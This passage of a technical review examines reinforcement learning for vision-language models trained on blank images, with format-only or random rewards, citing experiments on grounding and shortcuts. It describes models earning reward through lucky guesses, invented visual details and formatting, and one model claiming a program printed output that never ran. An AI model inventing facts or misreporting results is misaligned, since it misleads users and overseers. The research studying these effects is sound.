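Larger groups added only 0.70 points to the score after blank training, compared with 1.48 after intact training. One might expect the opposite, because right answers to blanked problems are rare and a larger group is more likely to include one. At an accuracy of 9.7%, by the formula for mixed groups, at most 40% of groups of five would be mixed, compared with at most 78% of groups of 15. Either the additional lucky answers taught the model little, or the noise of single runs hides their effect.

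### Which problems improved

MathVerse contains 788 problems, each in five versions with progressively less text. Zhang and colleagues publish the larger model's accuracy on four of the versions. Subtracting those results from the MathVerse total gives the result for the fifth, Vision Only, which puts even the question into the picture. For example, the blank-trained model solved 1,925 of the 3,940 items, and 1,577 of these correct answers were in the four published versions. That leaves 348 of the 788 Vision Only items, or 44.2%.

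| Version | Untrained | Intact training | Blank-image training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Dominant | 54.8 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| Text Lite | 48.7 | 50.6 | 49.0 |
| Vision Intensive | 45.9 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Vision Dominant | 45.8 | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Vision Only (by subtraction) | 30.7 | 33.2 | 44.2 |

Judging from the four published rows, training seems to mostly improve work with text. Training on intact inputs added 5.0 points where the text was fullest and no more than 1.9 elsewhere. Training on blank images added 3.9 points to the Text Dominant score and slightly lowered the Vision Intensive score.

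The last row doesn't fit this pattern. Training on blank images raised accuracy by 13.5 points on the version where the model must read everything from the picture. This version accounts for 106 of the 144 additional MathVerse items that the model solved after blank training. The blank-trained model beat the normally trained one on MathVerse as a whole only because of this version, as it was behind on the other four.

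Training on blank images is very unlikely to have improved the model's visual perception. The model may have become better at answering when the prompt contains little text, or at giving answers in a form the judge could recognize. Checking these explanations would require examining the model's responses.

### Accuracy when the test image is blank

After blank-image training, accuracy on blanked Geometry3K problems rose from 7.6% to 10.4% for the smaller model and from 9.7% to 14.1% for the larger one. Zhang and colleagues cite this as further evidence that larger models learn more from hallucinated trajectories. If these figures come from the test set, the gains are about 17 and 26 problems, and a difference of around ten problems could easily be chance.

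They also blanked the images in the four benchmark collections:

| Model | Training input | Real images | Blank images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Untrained | 39.72 | 23.82 | 15.90 |
| 3B | Intact | 44.74 | 26.12 | 18.62 |
| 3B | Blank image | 42.25 | 25.45 | 16.80 |
| 7B | Untrained | 50.89 | 29.20 | 21.69 |
| 7B | Intact | 53.52 | 30.68 | 22.84 |
| 7B | Blank image | 53.15 | 31.54 | 21.61 |

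Training on blanked problems gave the models no consistent advantage on blanked tests. The smaller model did slightly better after intact training and the larger one after blank training. On Geometry3K, too, blank training had no clear advantage over intact training when the images were blank, even on the training problems. This is good evidence against memorization as the explanation for the blind gain, because a blank-trained model that had memorized the answers to the questions it practiced 15 times should have done better on those questions.

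Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that the model learns general reasoning instead of "simply mimicking hallucinated content", but accuracy can't show this. Suppose a model admits in half its responses to the triangle problem that it can't see the figure and invents an angle in the other half. If training makes it invent an angle every time, it will give the correct answer, 70, more often, and its accuracy on blanked problems will rise. Its accuracy will also rise if it keeps inventing at the same rate but learns which numbers are common in textbooks. The reported figures are compatible with more invention, less invention or no change.

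When the images in the Vision Only problems are blank, neither the question nor the figure is left. By the same subtraction, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model matched the answer key on 36 of the 788 problems, the normally trained model on one and the blank-trained model on two. The trained models may have pointed out that there was no question, which would be a clear improvement, or they may have made up a problem and solved that instead, which would be a serious case of hallucination. Both responses score zero, so the scores can't distinguish between them.

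The paper also makes a smaller claim, that images can hinder small models. The evidence comes from MathVision, where the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 18.91% with blank images and 18.19% with real ones. The difference is about 22 problems in 3,040, and after either kind of training the model scored higher with real images.

### Rewards that don't depend on the right answer

If lucky answers cause the blind gain, it should disappear when the reward no longer depends on the answer key. Zhang and colleagues tested this for the smaller model by training it on blanked Geometry3K problems with different rewards:

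| Reward | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Format and accuracy | 42.25 | +2.53 |
| Accuracy only | 43.01 | +3.29 |
| Format only | 40.97 | +1.25 |

A format-only reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, yet it produced about half the gain of the combined reward. That part of the gain from training on blank inputs can arise without hallucination-inductive rewards, probably because a model that reliably marks its final answer loses fewer points to answers the judge can't find. This formatting effect may also help explain why blank training improved accuracy on intact Geometry3K problems within the first few steps, and why CLEVR was as useful as geometry.

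The format-only gain is uncertain. Scores rose by 4.00 points on MathVista and by less on MathVision and MathVerse, and fell by 1.20 points on We-Math. The two measurements of the untrained model on MathVista differ by 4.9 points, which is more than the gain there.

Rewarding accuracy alone did better than rewarding format alone on all four collections, by an average of 2.04 points. This is the paper's best evidence that rewarding right answers to blanked problems changes the model in a useful way. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison once, with one model size and one type of corruption, and did not test whether the result holds for the larger model or for random images.

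Accuracy alone also beat the combined reward, by 0.76 points. This may be noise, but GRPO could also explain it. At the starting accuracy of 7.6%, at least two-thirds of the groups of five answers contain no right answer. In those groups, the model can learn only formatting from the combined reward, and the training signal is at full strength even if the format weight is small. The paper doesn't state its weights, but the default reward code in its training software gives 90% to accuracy and 10% to format.

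Another experiment used blank images and no answer key. It followed a method from Wei and colleagues that counts the most common answer in each group of responses as correct, so the model was rewarded for giving its own most frequent answer. If three of five responses to the triangle problem give 60, those three are rewarded, although the right answer is 70. The larger model still improved, from 50.89 to 51.99 with Geometry3K and to 53.54 with MMR1-V0. These gains are about half and two-thirds as large, respectively, as those from blank-image training with the answer key.

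Zhang and colleagues compare these scores with 51.23 and 53.17 for majority-vote training on real images, and conclude that the two perform comparably. But the real-image scores are identical to those Wei and colleagues had published, whose untrained model scored 49.47, not the 50.89 that Zhang and colleagues' model scored. Relative to each group's own untrained model, real images brought gains of 1.76 and 3.70 points, and blank images brought 1.10 and 2.65. Blank images therefore recovered roughly 60% to 70% of the gain, though comparing results from two laboratories adds uncertainty.

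It is surprising that they recovered anything, because majority voting is supposed to work only if the model is usually right. When Wei and colleagues applied it to intact problems that the model seldom solved, the average fell from 49.47 to 44.11. The model is right even less often on geometry problems with blank images, yet training on them made it slightly better. One possible reason, which neither paper tests, is that a wrong majority on an intact problem teaches the model to misread figures or misapply rules, while a blank image gives it no figure to misread.

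### Why damaged training might help

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to sound textual reasoning in some of the rewarded hallucinated trajectories. In their one example, a trained model answered a problem incorrectly when it had the image, but focused on the question and answered correctly when the image was missing. They don't count how many of the rewarded responses were like this.

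*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) tested a model trained with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, by withholding the images from problems that should require them. The model often still reached the right answer by making up specific visual values or exploiting clues in the wording. These tests came after training, so they don't show what the reward strengthened during training on blank inputs, but they make it unlikely that sound reasoning accounts for all the correct answers. Sound reasoning about text also doesn't explain the gain from CLEVR, where the text gives the model almost nothing to reason with.

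The paper notes that reinforcement learning discourages hallucinated trajectories that fail, and that it changes a model less than training on worked examples does. These points could reasonably explain why the models didn't get worse, but not why they got better. The paper also doesn't count how often the models invented information before and after training, so it can't show that training limited hallucination.

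Training on damaged inputs sometimes works better than training on intact ones. Zhang and colleagues propose that this happens because corruption narrows the range of responses that can earn the reward. They argue that when the image is present, many low-quality responses also earn it and dilute what the model learns. The idea has some basis in the algorithm, since GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. But the few responses that earn the reward aren't necessarily good. On a blanked geometry problem, the rewarded response is usually the one whose number happened to match, and its reasoning may be no better than that of the others.

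The apparent advantage of training on damaged inputs may also be due to chance. The paper compares training on damaged and intact inputs in ten cases that use an answer key and five responses per question. Training on damaged inputs scored higher in two of them, by 0.71 and 0.44 points.

### General reasoning or reliance on text

Zhang and colleagues claim both that the model learns general reasoning and that current reinforcement learning leads models to rely more on "textual priors", meaning expectations that come from the wording of a question. The claims are compatible if the first is about skills and the second is about where the model gets its information, but they need different evidence.

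If training made a model rely more on text, removing the images should hurt it less than before. After training on intact inputs, the drop from blanking the benchmark images instead grew, from 15.90 to 18.62 points in the smaller model and from 21.69 to 22.84 in the larger one. With the images blanked, all six models kept between 57% and 60% of their scores with real images. By this measure, the models depended on images about as much after training on intact inputs as before.

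The results better fit the narrower claim that much of what the models learned didn't come from the images. Training the larger model on blank images raised its average by 2.26 points with real test images and by 2.34 with blank ones, so what it learned helped about equally in both conditions. The model may have learned to reason better, but the format-only result shows that it could also have learned something more superficial.

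Reliance on text is easier to see with medical questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared a model trained by reinforcement learning on text alone with one trained on images and text. Both reached 63% on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, up from 54% before training. With blank images, the text-trained model still scored 51%, or 81% of its normal accuracy. The other model's answers also rarely depended on what the image showed. In one example, the researchers substituted a different type of image, and the text-trained model hallucinated reasoning to justify its answer. One example is not enough to tell whether training made such hallucinations more frequent.

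Zhang and colleagues also examined their models' attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. They report that the trained model still attends to the image when there is one and fills the gaps with hallucination when the input is damaged. This analysis covers only one problem, the same one that illustrates sound textual reasoning. It also counts against their own suggestion that training shifts reliance toward text.

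A larger analysis found a slight shift toward images. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, used GRPO to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on four tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. They compared the average attention per image token and per text token with the average over the whole input, which was set to 1. During training, the figure for image tokens rose from 0.340 to 0.358, while that for text tokens fell from 2.698 to 2.660. The models also got better at questions about what the pictures showed, and directly increasing the untrained model's attention to images reproduced part of that improvement. In the lake task, the holes are visible only in the picture, so a model that ignores the picture will seldom reach the goal and earn the reward.

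## Experiments on whether the model learns to use the image

A model may pay more attention to the image without having learned anything from its training images. Comparing blind training with ordinary training on the same questions tests this learning more directly. Ye and colleagues made this comparison with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, using 1,288 training problems and 601 test problems from Geometry3K. Each run lasted 100 GRPO steps and rewarded only correct answers. They froze the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into tokens, so training changed only the language part.

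The runs differed in what came with each question: the real diagram, a gray canvas, no image, or a caption that an untrained copy of the model had written without seeing the question. With real test images, the untrained model solved 17.5% of the problems. The table gives the gains over the untrained model in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

| Training input | Gain with real test images | Share of real-image gain | Gain with gray test images | Gain with no test image |
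|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | +23.8 | 100% | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Caption | +17.1 | 72% | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | 57% | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | 52% | +1.4 | +3.2 |

The gain from gray-canvas training was larger at 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 42.8% after gray-canvas training and to 48.3% after real-image training, so gray-canvas training produced 78% of the real-image gain. These figures come from one run of each kind, and the 95% interval for the share is 64% to 92%.

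Better formatting can't explain all of the gain from gray-canvas training. The grading program found no answer in the smaller model's initial responses to 104 of the 601 problems, and a model that only learned to state its answers would improve on those. On the other 497, gray-canvas training still recovered 51% of the gain from training on real images.

### Using an image and learning from images

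A model trained on gray canvases improves by 12.5 points when given real images, but hardly at all when given the gray canvases it trained on. The triangle problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the untrained model reads the 40-degree mark correctly but doesn't halve the remainder, and so answers 140. During blind training, it earns rewards for responses that invent an angle, halve the remainder correctly and happen to match the answer key, so it gets better at halving. When it then gets the real diagram, it still reads 40 degrees correctly, but now halves the remainder and answers 70. On a gray canvas, it still has to guess the angle, so better halving rarely helps.

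The improvement depends on having an image at test time, although the model did not learn it from images. A drop in accuracy after removing the test images therefore shows that the model uses images, but not that it learned to use them during reinforcement learning. The drop is evidence against a stronger claim in *Thinking with Deltas*, that the usual reward leads a model to treat images as noise. After training on real diagrams, Ye and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model solved 41.3% of the problems with the diagrams and 10.9% with gray canvases in their place.

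### Blind gains in physics

Xiang and colleagues also found blind gains in physics. They used another model to select about 8,000 physics problems that seemed to need their images, then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on them with either the original images or black ones. Their test, SeePhys Pro, presents each problem in four versions, from text alone to a single picture containing both the diagram and the handwritten question.

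| Training | All information in text | All information in the picture | Picture score as a share of text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.9% | 6.4% | 65% |
| Original images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 59% |
| Black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 62% |

After training on the original images, the model's score on the picture version trailed its score on the text version by 7.5 points, up from 3.5. The gap should have shrunk if training had mainly taught the model to read diagrams. Most of the increase reflects higher scores overall, since the last column changed little, but the gap gives no sign that the model got better at reading diagrams. After blind training, the gap was 7.9 points.

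Xiang and colleagues also deleted increasing amounts of text from the training problems, with the images still black. Blind training raised accuracy on MathVerse by 26.6 points at its best checkpoint when a quarter of the text was gone, but the gain was close to zero when all of it was gone. The model must therefore have learned mostly from the questions' wording, whether it learned a method for solving them or which answers are common. However, the same model gained clearly more from the original images on two other physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench.

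### Separating the visual skills

A score on geometry problems mixes reading the figure with reasoning about it. To measure the visual part alone, Ye and colleagues built tasks that need almost no reasoning, and varied how much help the model gets in finding the right spot in the picture. Most use a coordinate plot with labeled points, such as one where the lowest point, K8, lies at (−1, −1):

- Reading a marked value: the question names K8, an arrow points to it, and the model gives its x-coordinate.
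- Locating a named point: the question names K8, but there is no arrow.
- Finding a point from a description: the question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate, so the model must first work out that this is K8.

They also made a second version of each scene that differs in one fact. In this scene's second version, K8 lies at (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the correct answer changes from −1 to 6. On a set of 1,200 such pairs, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that ignores the picture and always gives its most probable answer will answer both versions the same way, so it can't earn credit by guessing, as it could under hallucination-inductive rewards.

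Training the smaller model on Geometry3K had very different effects on these skills:

| Skill | Untrained | Real-image training | Gray-canvas training | Training with no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a marked value | 32.0% | +14.3 | +13.8 | +10.8 |
| Locating a named point | 45.5% | +1.8 | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| Reading a table cell by its headers | 86.7% | +1.9 | +2.3 | +2.3 |

(The tasks use different kinds of pictures, so the untrained scores don't show which skill is harder.)

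The model became much better at reading marked values even when it trained on gray rectangles, which can't have taught it to read a plot. It presumably got better at turning what it already perceived into an answer. Its ability to locate a named point hardly changed after training on real images and became slightly worse after training on gray rectangles.

They measured the third skill, finding a described point, on models trained on ViRL39K, a public collection of visual reasoning questions. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 10 points. The blind-trained models ended within 4 points of those trained on real images, so here too the images contributed little.

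The 7-billion-parameter model learned something from the Geometry3K images. After training on the real images, its accuracy at locating named points rose by 3.5 percentage points, and by 3.8 on a freshly generated copy of the task. The changes after gray-canvas training, 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points, are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) also found that benchmark scores do not show what changed. The scores improved from the base model to the one trained with reinforcement learning, but separate measures of vision, reasoning and the connection between them did not rise steadily.

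### Grounding can decline while scores rise

When Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model on Geometry3K for 400 steps instead of 100, with real images throughout, it lost some of the grounding it had started with. They ran this experiment twice:

| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Locating a named point, run 1 | Locating a named point, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
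| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

By the end, the model solved about two and a half times as many geometry problems as at the start, but it located named points less reliably than before any training. Ye and colleagues call this "grounding corrosion", and a developer who watched only the benchmark score would have missed it. In the first run, the score was almost the same at steps 100 and 400, yet 137 of the 601 answers had switched between right and wrong.

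The cause of the loss of grounding is unclear. Unlike the shorter runs, these also trained the vision encoder, used an unfiltered version of the dataset and rewarded formatting, and any of these changes could be responsible. The geometry scores also fell by more than 4 points after step 200, so the loss of grounding may be part of a general decline from training too long on a small dataset rather than a specific effect of rewarding answers that ignore the picture.

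Each of the three 100-step blind runs with a gray canvas lost between 45 and 51 of the named-point pairs that the untrained model had solved, and all three lost 39 of the same pairs. If the losses had been random, the runs would have shared almost none. Within the lost pairs, all three runs got the same 40 pictures wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. The most common error was answering 1 when the correct coordinate was −1.

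Since the runs used different random seeds, this agreement probably comes from what they had in common, including their starting model. If that model was already about equally likely to answer −1 or 1 on a picture, a small shift in training could push every run toward the same answer. The training images, or their absence, can't be the whole explanation, because at least one model trained on real images gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 39 pictures.

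### Training on scenes that require the image

Ye and colleagues next trained the 7-billion-parameter model on questions that are nearly impossible to answer without looking. They generated 2,880 training questions about scenes with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate of a point known only by its description, and half asked for the label of that point. The reward again covered format as well as correctness. They then tested the model on new scenes with 20 points, which were more crowded than any in training:

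| Skill on 20-point scenes | Untrained | Gray canvases, step 30 | Real images, step 30 | Real images, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a described point | 42.5% | 38.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| Locating a named point | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Reading a marked value | 61.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |

This is the opposite of the Geometry3K result. Training with real images doubled the model's accuracy at finding a described point, while blind training with the same questions and reward added essentially nothing. In four pairs of runs with different seeds, real-image training was ahead by 33.5 to 38.0 points at step 30. The blind runs stopped there, so there is no blind result to compare with the 87.5% that real-image training reached at step 100.

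The model also improved on the two question types it had not practiced. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on the separate set of named-point pairs, which Ye and colleagues had built before the training scenes. It improved less on pictures in other formats, by at most 5.3 points.

The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the model received the same visual tokens for a given picture before and after training. The language part must have learned to use them better. Zhang, Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their four tasks, although they did not freeze the encoder in the same way or run a blind control. They trained small classifiers to extract facts about a scene from the model's internal activations. In the frozen-lake task, the classifiers' accuracy stayed between 66% and 69% on the encoder's output throughout training, but rose from 81% to 92% in a middle layer of the language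 part.

### Why blind training failed on these scenes

Before training, Ye and colleagues had the model answer each question 16 times without its image, and only 133 of 46,080 responses (0.3%) were correct. At the first step of blind training, no more than 5% of the groups for coordinate questions contained both a right and a wrong answer, and none of the groups for label questions did. With real images, the figures were at least 57% and 87%, respectively. The models trained blind therefore had little to learn from except formatting. They learned to format their answers almost perfectly, but this did not help them find points.

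When the untrained model received a gray canvas, it always answered with the coordinate 0, which is never correct because 0 is not among the 14 coordinates in these scenes. After one of the blind runs, the model was right on 5% of gray 8-point scenes and 6% of gray 12-point scenes, because it had switched to a coordinate that does occur. Training had apparently replaced a made-up answer that never earned the reward with one that sometimes earned it by luck. Training could not have made the model invent answers more often in this test, since the model already did so every time.

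The experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations for the reversal. Blind training on Geometry3K rewards some lucky guesses, and the questions also contain geometry that a model can practice without the diagram. The coordinate scenes offer neither, so blind training might fail there because unfounded answers go unrewarded or because the text contains nothing worth learning.

### Giving the answer away in a caption

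In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues kept the scenes and images but gave the model an easier way to earn the reward by adding a detailed caption of each image to the prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model that had not seen the question wrote the captions. Using the caption alone, the untrained model could answer 58.0% of the coordinate questions on 8-point scenes and 44.5% on 12-point scenes.

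Captions gave the model an easier way to earn reward, and it earned as much as before, with between 97% and 99% of its training answers correct by step 30. But its accuracy at finding described points in new pictures without captions rose by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 for runs with the same seeds trained without captions. Supplying captions at test time as well raised accuracy to between 61.0% and 65.5%, still below every run trained on the images alone.

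This is the clearest evidence that models can learn different skills from the same reward, because the scenes, questions and answer key were identical. However, it isn't an example of hallucination-inductive rewards, because a model that takes a coordinate from an accurate caption has good grounds for its answer. The experiment shows that a model may not learn to use the image when it can earn the reward another way. When guesses often succeed, a model can also earn the reward by inventing the missing detail, so the same effect is plausible there, but the caption runs don't test it.

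### Measuring visual necessity

To predict which questions will teach a model to look, Ye and colleagues compare how often the untrained model succeeds with and without the picture:

visual necessity = success rate with the image − success rate without it.

They estimate each rate from 16 responses. If a model solves a problem in 12 of 16 attempts with the image and in 2 of 16 without it, the visual necessity is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. They also require the model to succeed in some attempts with the image and fail in others, since otherwise GRPO has no difference in correctness to learn from. About 93% of the constructed questions had a positive visual necessity and met this requirement.

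The name "visual necessity" is slightly misleading because the measure also depends on the model's ability. A model that can't read a diagram fails with or without it, so the visual necessity is zero even if the diagram is essential. For studying hallucination, the success rate without the image is more informative alone because it is an upper bound on how often hallucination can be rewarded at the start of training. That bound is 0.3% for the constructed questions, whereas the untrained model answered about 25% of held-out ViRL39K questions correctly without images.

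Replacing all ordinary training data with constructed scenes would be a poor bargain, so they also tested mixtures. Each run had the same number of training questions and lasted 30 steps:

| Share of constructed questions | Finding a described point (20-point scenes) | Held-out ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0% | 50.9% |
| None | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| One-third | 74.5% | 51.9% |
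| Two-thirds | 74.0% | 52.2% |
| All | 80.0% | 41.9% |

(The scenes here come from a different test set from the one above, so the untrained score differs slightly.)

Mixtures in which constructed scenes made up a third of the training data produced more than 80% of the largest gain. The model kept its original accuracy on ordinary questions but missed most of the improvement that ordinary training would have brought. Training on constructed scenes alone lowered its performance on ordinary questions, mainly multiple-choice ones. Each mixture was run only once, so the small difference between one-third and two-thirds is not evidence that either is better.

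The evidence for this remedy is still narrow. All the trained models belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family, and the scenes are synthetic plots for which a program can supply every correct answer. With photographs, it is much harder to establish that a question needs the image. A second set of constructed paired scenes improved the models' ability to read marked values in four different training setups, but not their ability to locate named points. Ye and colleagues also did not count invented details in the models' reasoning, so their results do not show whether the rewards make a model hallucinate more.

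### Hearing with the eyes

Sound offers an even easier shortcut, because the picture usually reveals the answer. If a video shows a cello and the question is whether there is a cello sound, a model can answer "yes" from the image and earn the full reward. It may even describe the sound of a cello while a trumpet is playing, which is clearly a hallucination. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, measured this tendency by swapping pictures and sounds between clips. For two clips with different answers to the same question, they tested all four combinations and calculated how much each swap changed the model's preference between the answers. Their index is the picture's share of the total effect:

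Shortcut Index = |image effect| / (|audio effect| + |image effect|).

A model that answers questions about sound using only the sound has an index of 0. Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts images and audio, had an index of 0.48, so the picture mattered about as much as the sound. HumanOmniV2, which other developers made from it with supervised training and GRPO, had an index of 0.50, which is not a significant change. In a separate run, GRPO with only accuracy and format rewards increased the image effect about twice as much as the audio effect, but the index rose by only 0.003. Reinforcement learning seems to have preserved the model's existing reliance on the image when answering questions about sound.

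Ma and Lin then used supervised training on the correct answers for the swapped clips, with the sound determining the answer to each question about sound. This cut the index on new questions by 59.9%, from 0.56 to 0.22, and the improvement lasted through more than 8,000 further steps of GRPO. When they instead mixed swapped clips into the GRPO data, the index fell by only 0.021.

This effect is much weaker than the one Ye and colleagues got from mixing in their coordinate scenes. One possible reason is that the shortcut still often works. An answer based on the picture is right half the time across the four combinations of two clips, whereas guessing a coordinate without looking almost always fails.

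Text-only training can also improve performance on audio tasks. *Omni-R1* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni reached 68.2% on audio questions after GRPO on written questions alone, compared with 68.6% after GRPO on questions with audio. The written questions were complete without audio, so the model had no missing sounds to invent. However, *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) found that text-only training improved reasoning about sound and video but made perception worse, and that a smaller round of reinforcement learning with sound and video restored perception.

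### Answering from one image out of several

A model given several images can use one and ignore the rest. *ASTERISM* examined 32,688 questions from 19 public benchmarks and found that 21.2% can be answered from a single image and another 3.0% from the text alone. It removed these questions and kept those that need more than one image. It then tested 23 models with either all the images visible or only one, with the others grayed out. Showing one image typically produced 78% of the accuracy gain over text alone that showing all the images did on the removed questions, but only 18% on the questions that were kept.

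Models take the shortcut of answering from a single image even where it doesn't work. On the questions that need several images, 75% to 85% of three models' wrong answers matched an answer the same model had given from a single image. Wrong options picked at random would have matched 46% to 53% of the time. A model can base such an answer on something it really saw, so the answer is not necessarily hallucinated.

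Ordinary GRPO did little to change this. After training on about 49,000 questions with several images, the three models' scores changed by +1.0, −0.9 and +1.0 points. *ASTERISM* kept the reward but changed how GRPO distributes it within a response. The method compares each token's probability given all the images with its probability given whichever single image makes it most likely. Tokens that depend on more than one image get a larger share of the advantage, so in a correct response, a comparison between two pictures gets more credit than a description of one.

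The new method raised the three scores by 6.0, 2.6 and 4.9 points over the untrained models. When the developers shuffled the weights among the tokens, the model they tested scored slightly below ordinary GRPO, so the gain depended on crediting the right tokens. Compared with GRPO, the new method also reduced the share of wrong answers that repeated a one-image answer by up to 7.7 points.

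## Control experiments with random and format-only rewards

Gains from training with missing information should be tested against a reward that does not depend on the answer key, a control similar to the shuffled weights in *ASTERISM*. If the gains persist under that reward, almost any reward would have produced them, and the model may have learned nothing from the invented details in the rewarded responses.

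In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on written mathematics problems with no missing information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, using GRPO with 16 responses per question, and varied the reward. The table shows the gains in percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, of which the model solved 49.4% before this training.

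| Reward | Responses that earn it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those that match a most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with a probability of 50% | +21.4 |
| Format | Those with something in the answer box | +13.8 |

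Rewarding responses by coin flip produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, and rewarding wrong answers produced a larger share. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the right value, so matching them often meant the reasoning was largely sound. A response also needs a readable answer to match any label, right or wrong.

Other model families responded differently. The OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Meta's Llama 3 models generally stayed the same or got worse with spurious ones. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably, especially with small models. This matters for blind training because Zhang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-VL, from the same generation of Alibaba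 models.

### Why a random reward has no direction

It is tempting to think that random rewards work because most of the rewarded answers happen to be right. But if most of the rewarded answers are right, so are most of the penalized ones. The five responses to the blanked triangle problem show why the effects cancel. Suppose a coin flip decides each reward:

1. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.
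2. The coin ignores what a response contains, so all five responses have the same expected advantage.
3. Five equal numbers that sum to zero must each be zero.

The response that invents 40 degrees and answers 70 therefore has an expected advantage of zero, as does the one that leaves out the halving. In any single group, some responses still gain probability and others lose it, so the model keeps changing, but on average the rewards don't push it in any particular direction.

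### How clipping could add one

Clipping can break this balance. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, eight in Shao and colleagues' setup. After the first update, a token's probability may differ from what it was when the model wrote the response. With their clipping margin of 0.2, the effect depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

- Between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes are equally strong on average and cancel.
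- Above 1.2, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but keeps the downward ones, so the token tends to fall back.
- Below 0.8, it ignores further downward pushes but keeps the upward ones, so the token tends to recover.

These corrections affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper clipping limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The token can therefore keep its random gains, while clipping still helps it recover if it falls below 0.68. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.024 and 0.016, so clipping works against both gains and losses. Over many updates, this could make the model's already likely outputs even more likely.

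To test this, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, or changed the batch sizes so that it never took effect. Random rewards then did not reliably improve performance over 650 steps, although some runs without clipping reached high scores by chance. Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a hypothesis in 2025, and the abstract of their February 2026 revision presents it as the explanation.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation. They trained the same model with similar settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

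That calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under a random reward, the large unclipped part has no consistent direction, so its contributions partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A correction one-seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would match that total after roughly 300 updates (17²).

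Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes the model's output less varied, but they find no fixed link between variety and accuracy. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and flaws in evaluation. Both teams saw improvement in some runs without clipping, so clipping can't be necessary for every gain from random rewards, but whether it makes them more likely is unsettled.

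### Habits the model already had

Clipping might explain why a random reward changes a model, but not why the change improves its answers. Shao and colleagues argue that training improves them by bringing out useful habits from pretraining. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it had no way to run it. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. During training with random rewards, the share of responses with code eventually reached 95.6%.

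The model might write code mainly for easier problems, so Shao and colleagues also manipulated its use of code directly. Making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they withheld the format reward from responses that contained code, that reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the incorrect-label reward worked as well on MATH-500 with this restriction as without it, so code can't be the whole explanation. They mention less repetition as another habit that training can bring out.

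Changing the prompt can produce some of the improvement without reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the team's, with official or standardized evaluations. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which needs no training.

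A model that writes code without running it can also hallucinate the output. In one example, the model writes a short program for the distance between two points and then states that the program printed 10.816653826391969. The number is correct, but no program ran. If the model writes more code, it will probably make more claims like this, even though a random reward doesn't favor them. Shao and colleagues counted responses with code but not invented outputs, so we don't know how much invented outputs increased, if at all. Their result still shows that a change in what a model writes during training is not evidence that the reward selected for it.

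### Answers the model had already seen

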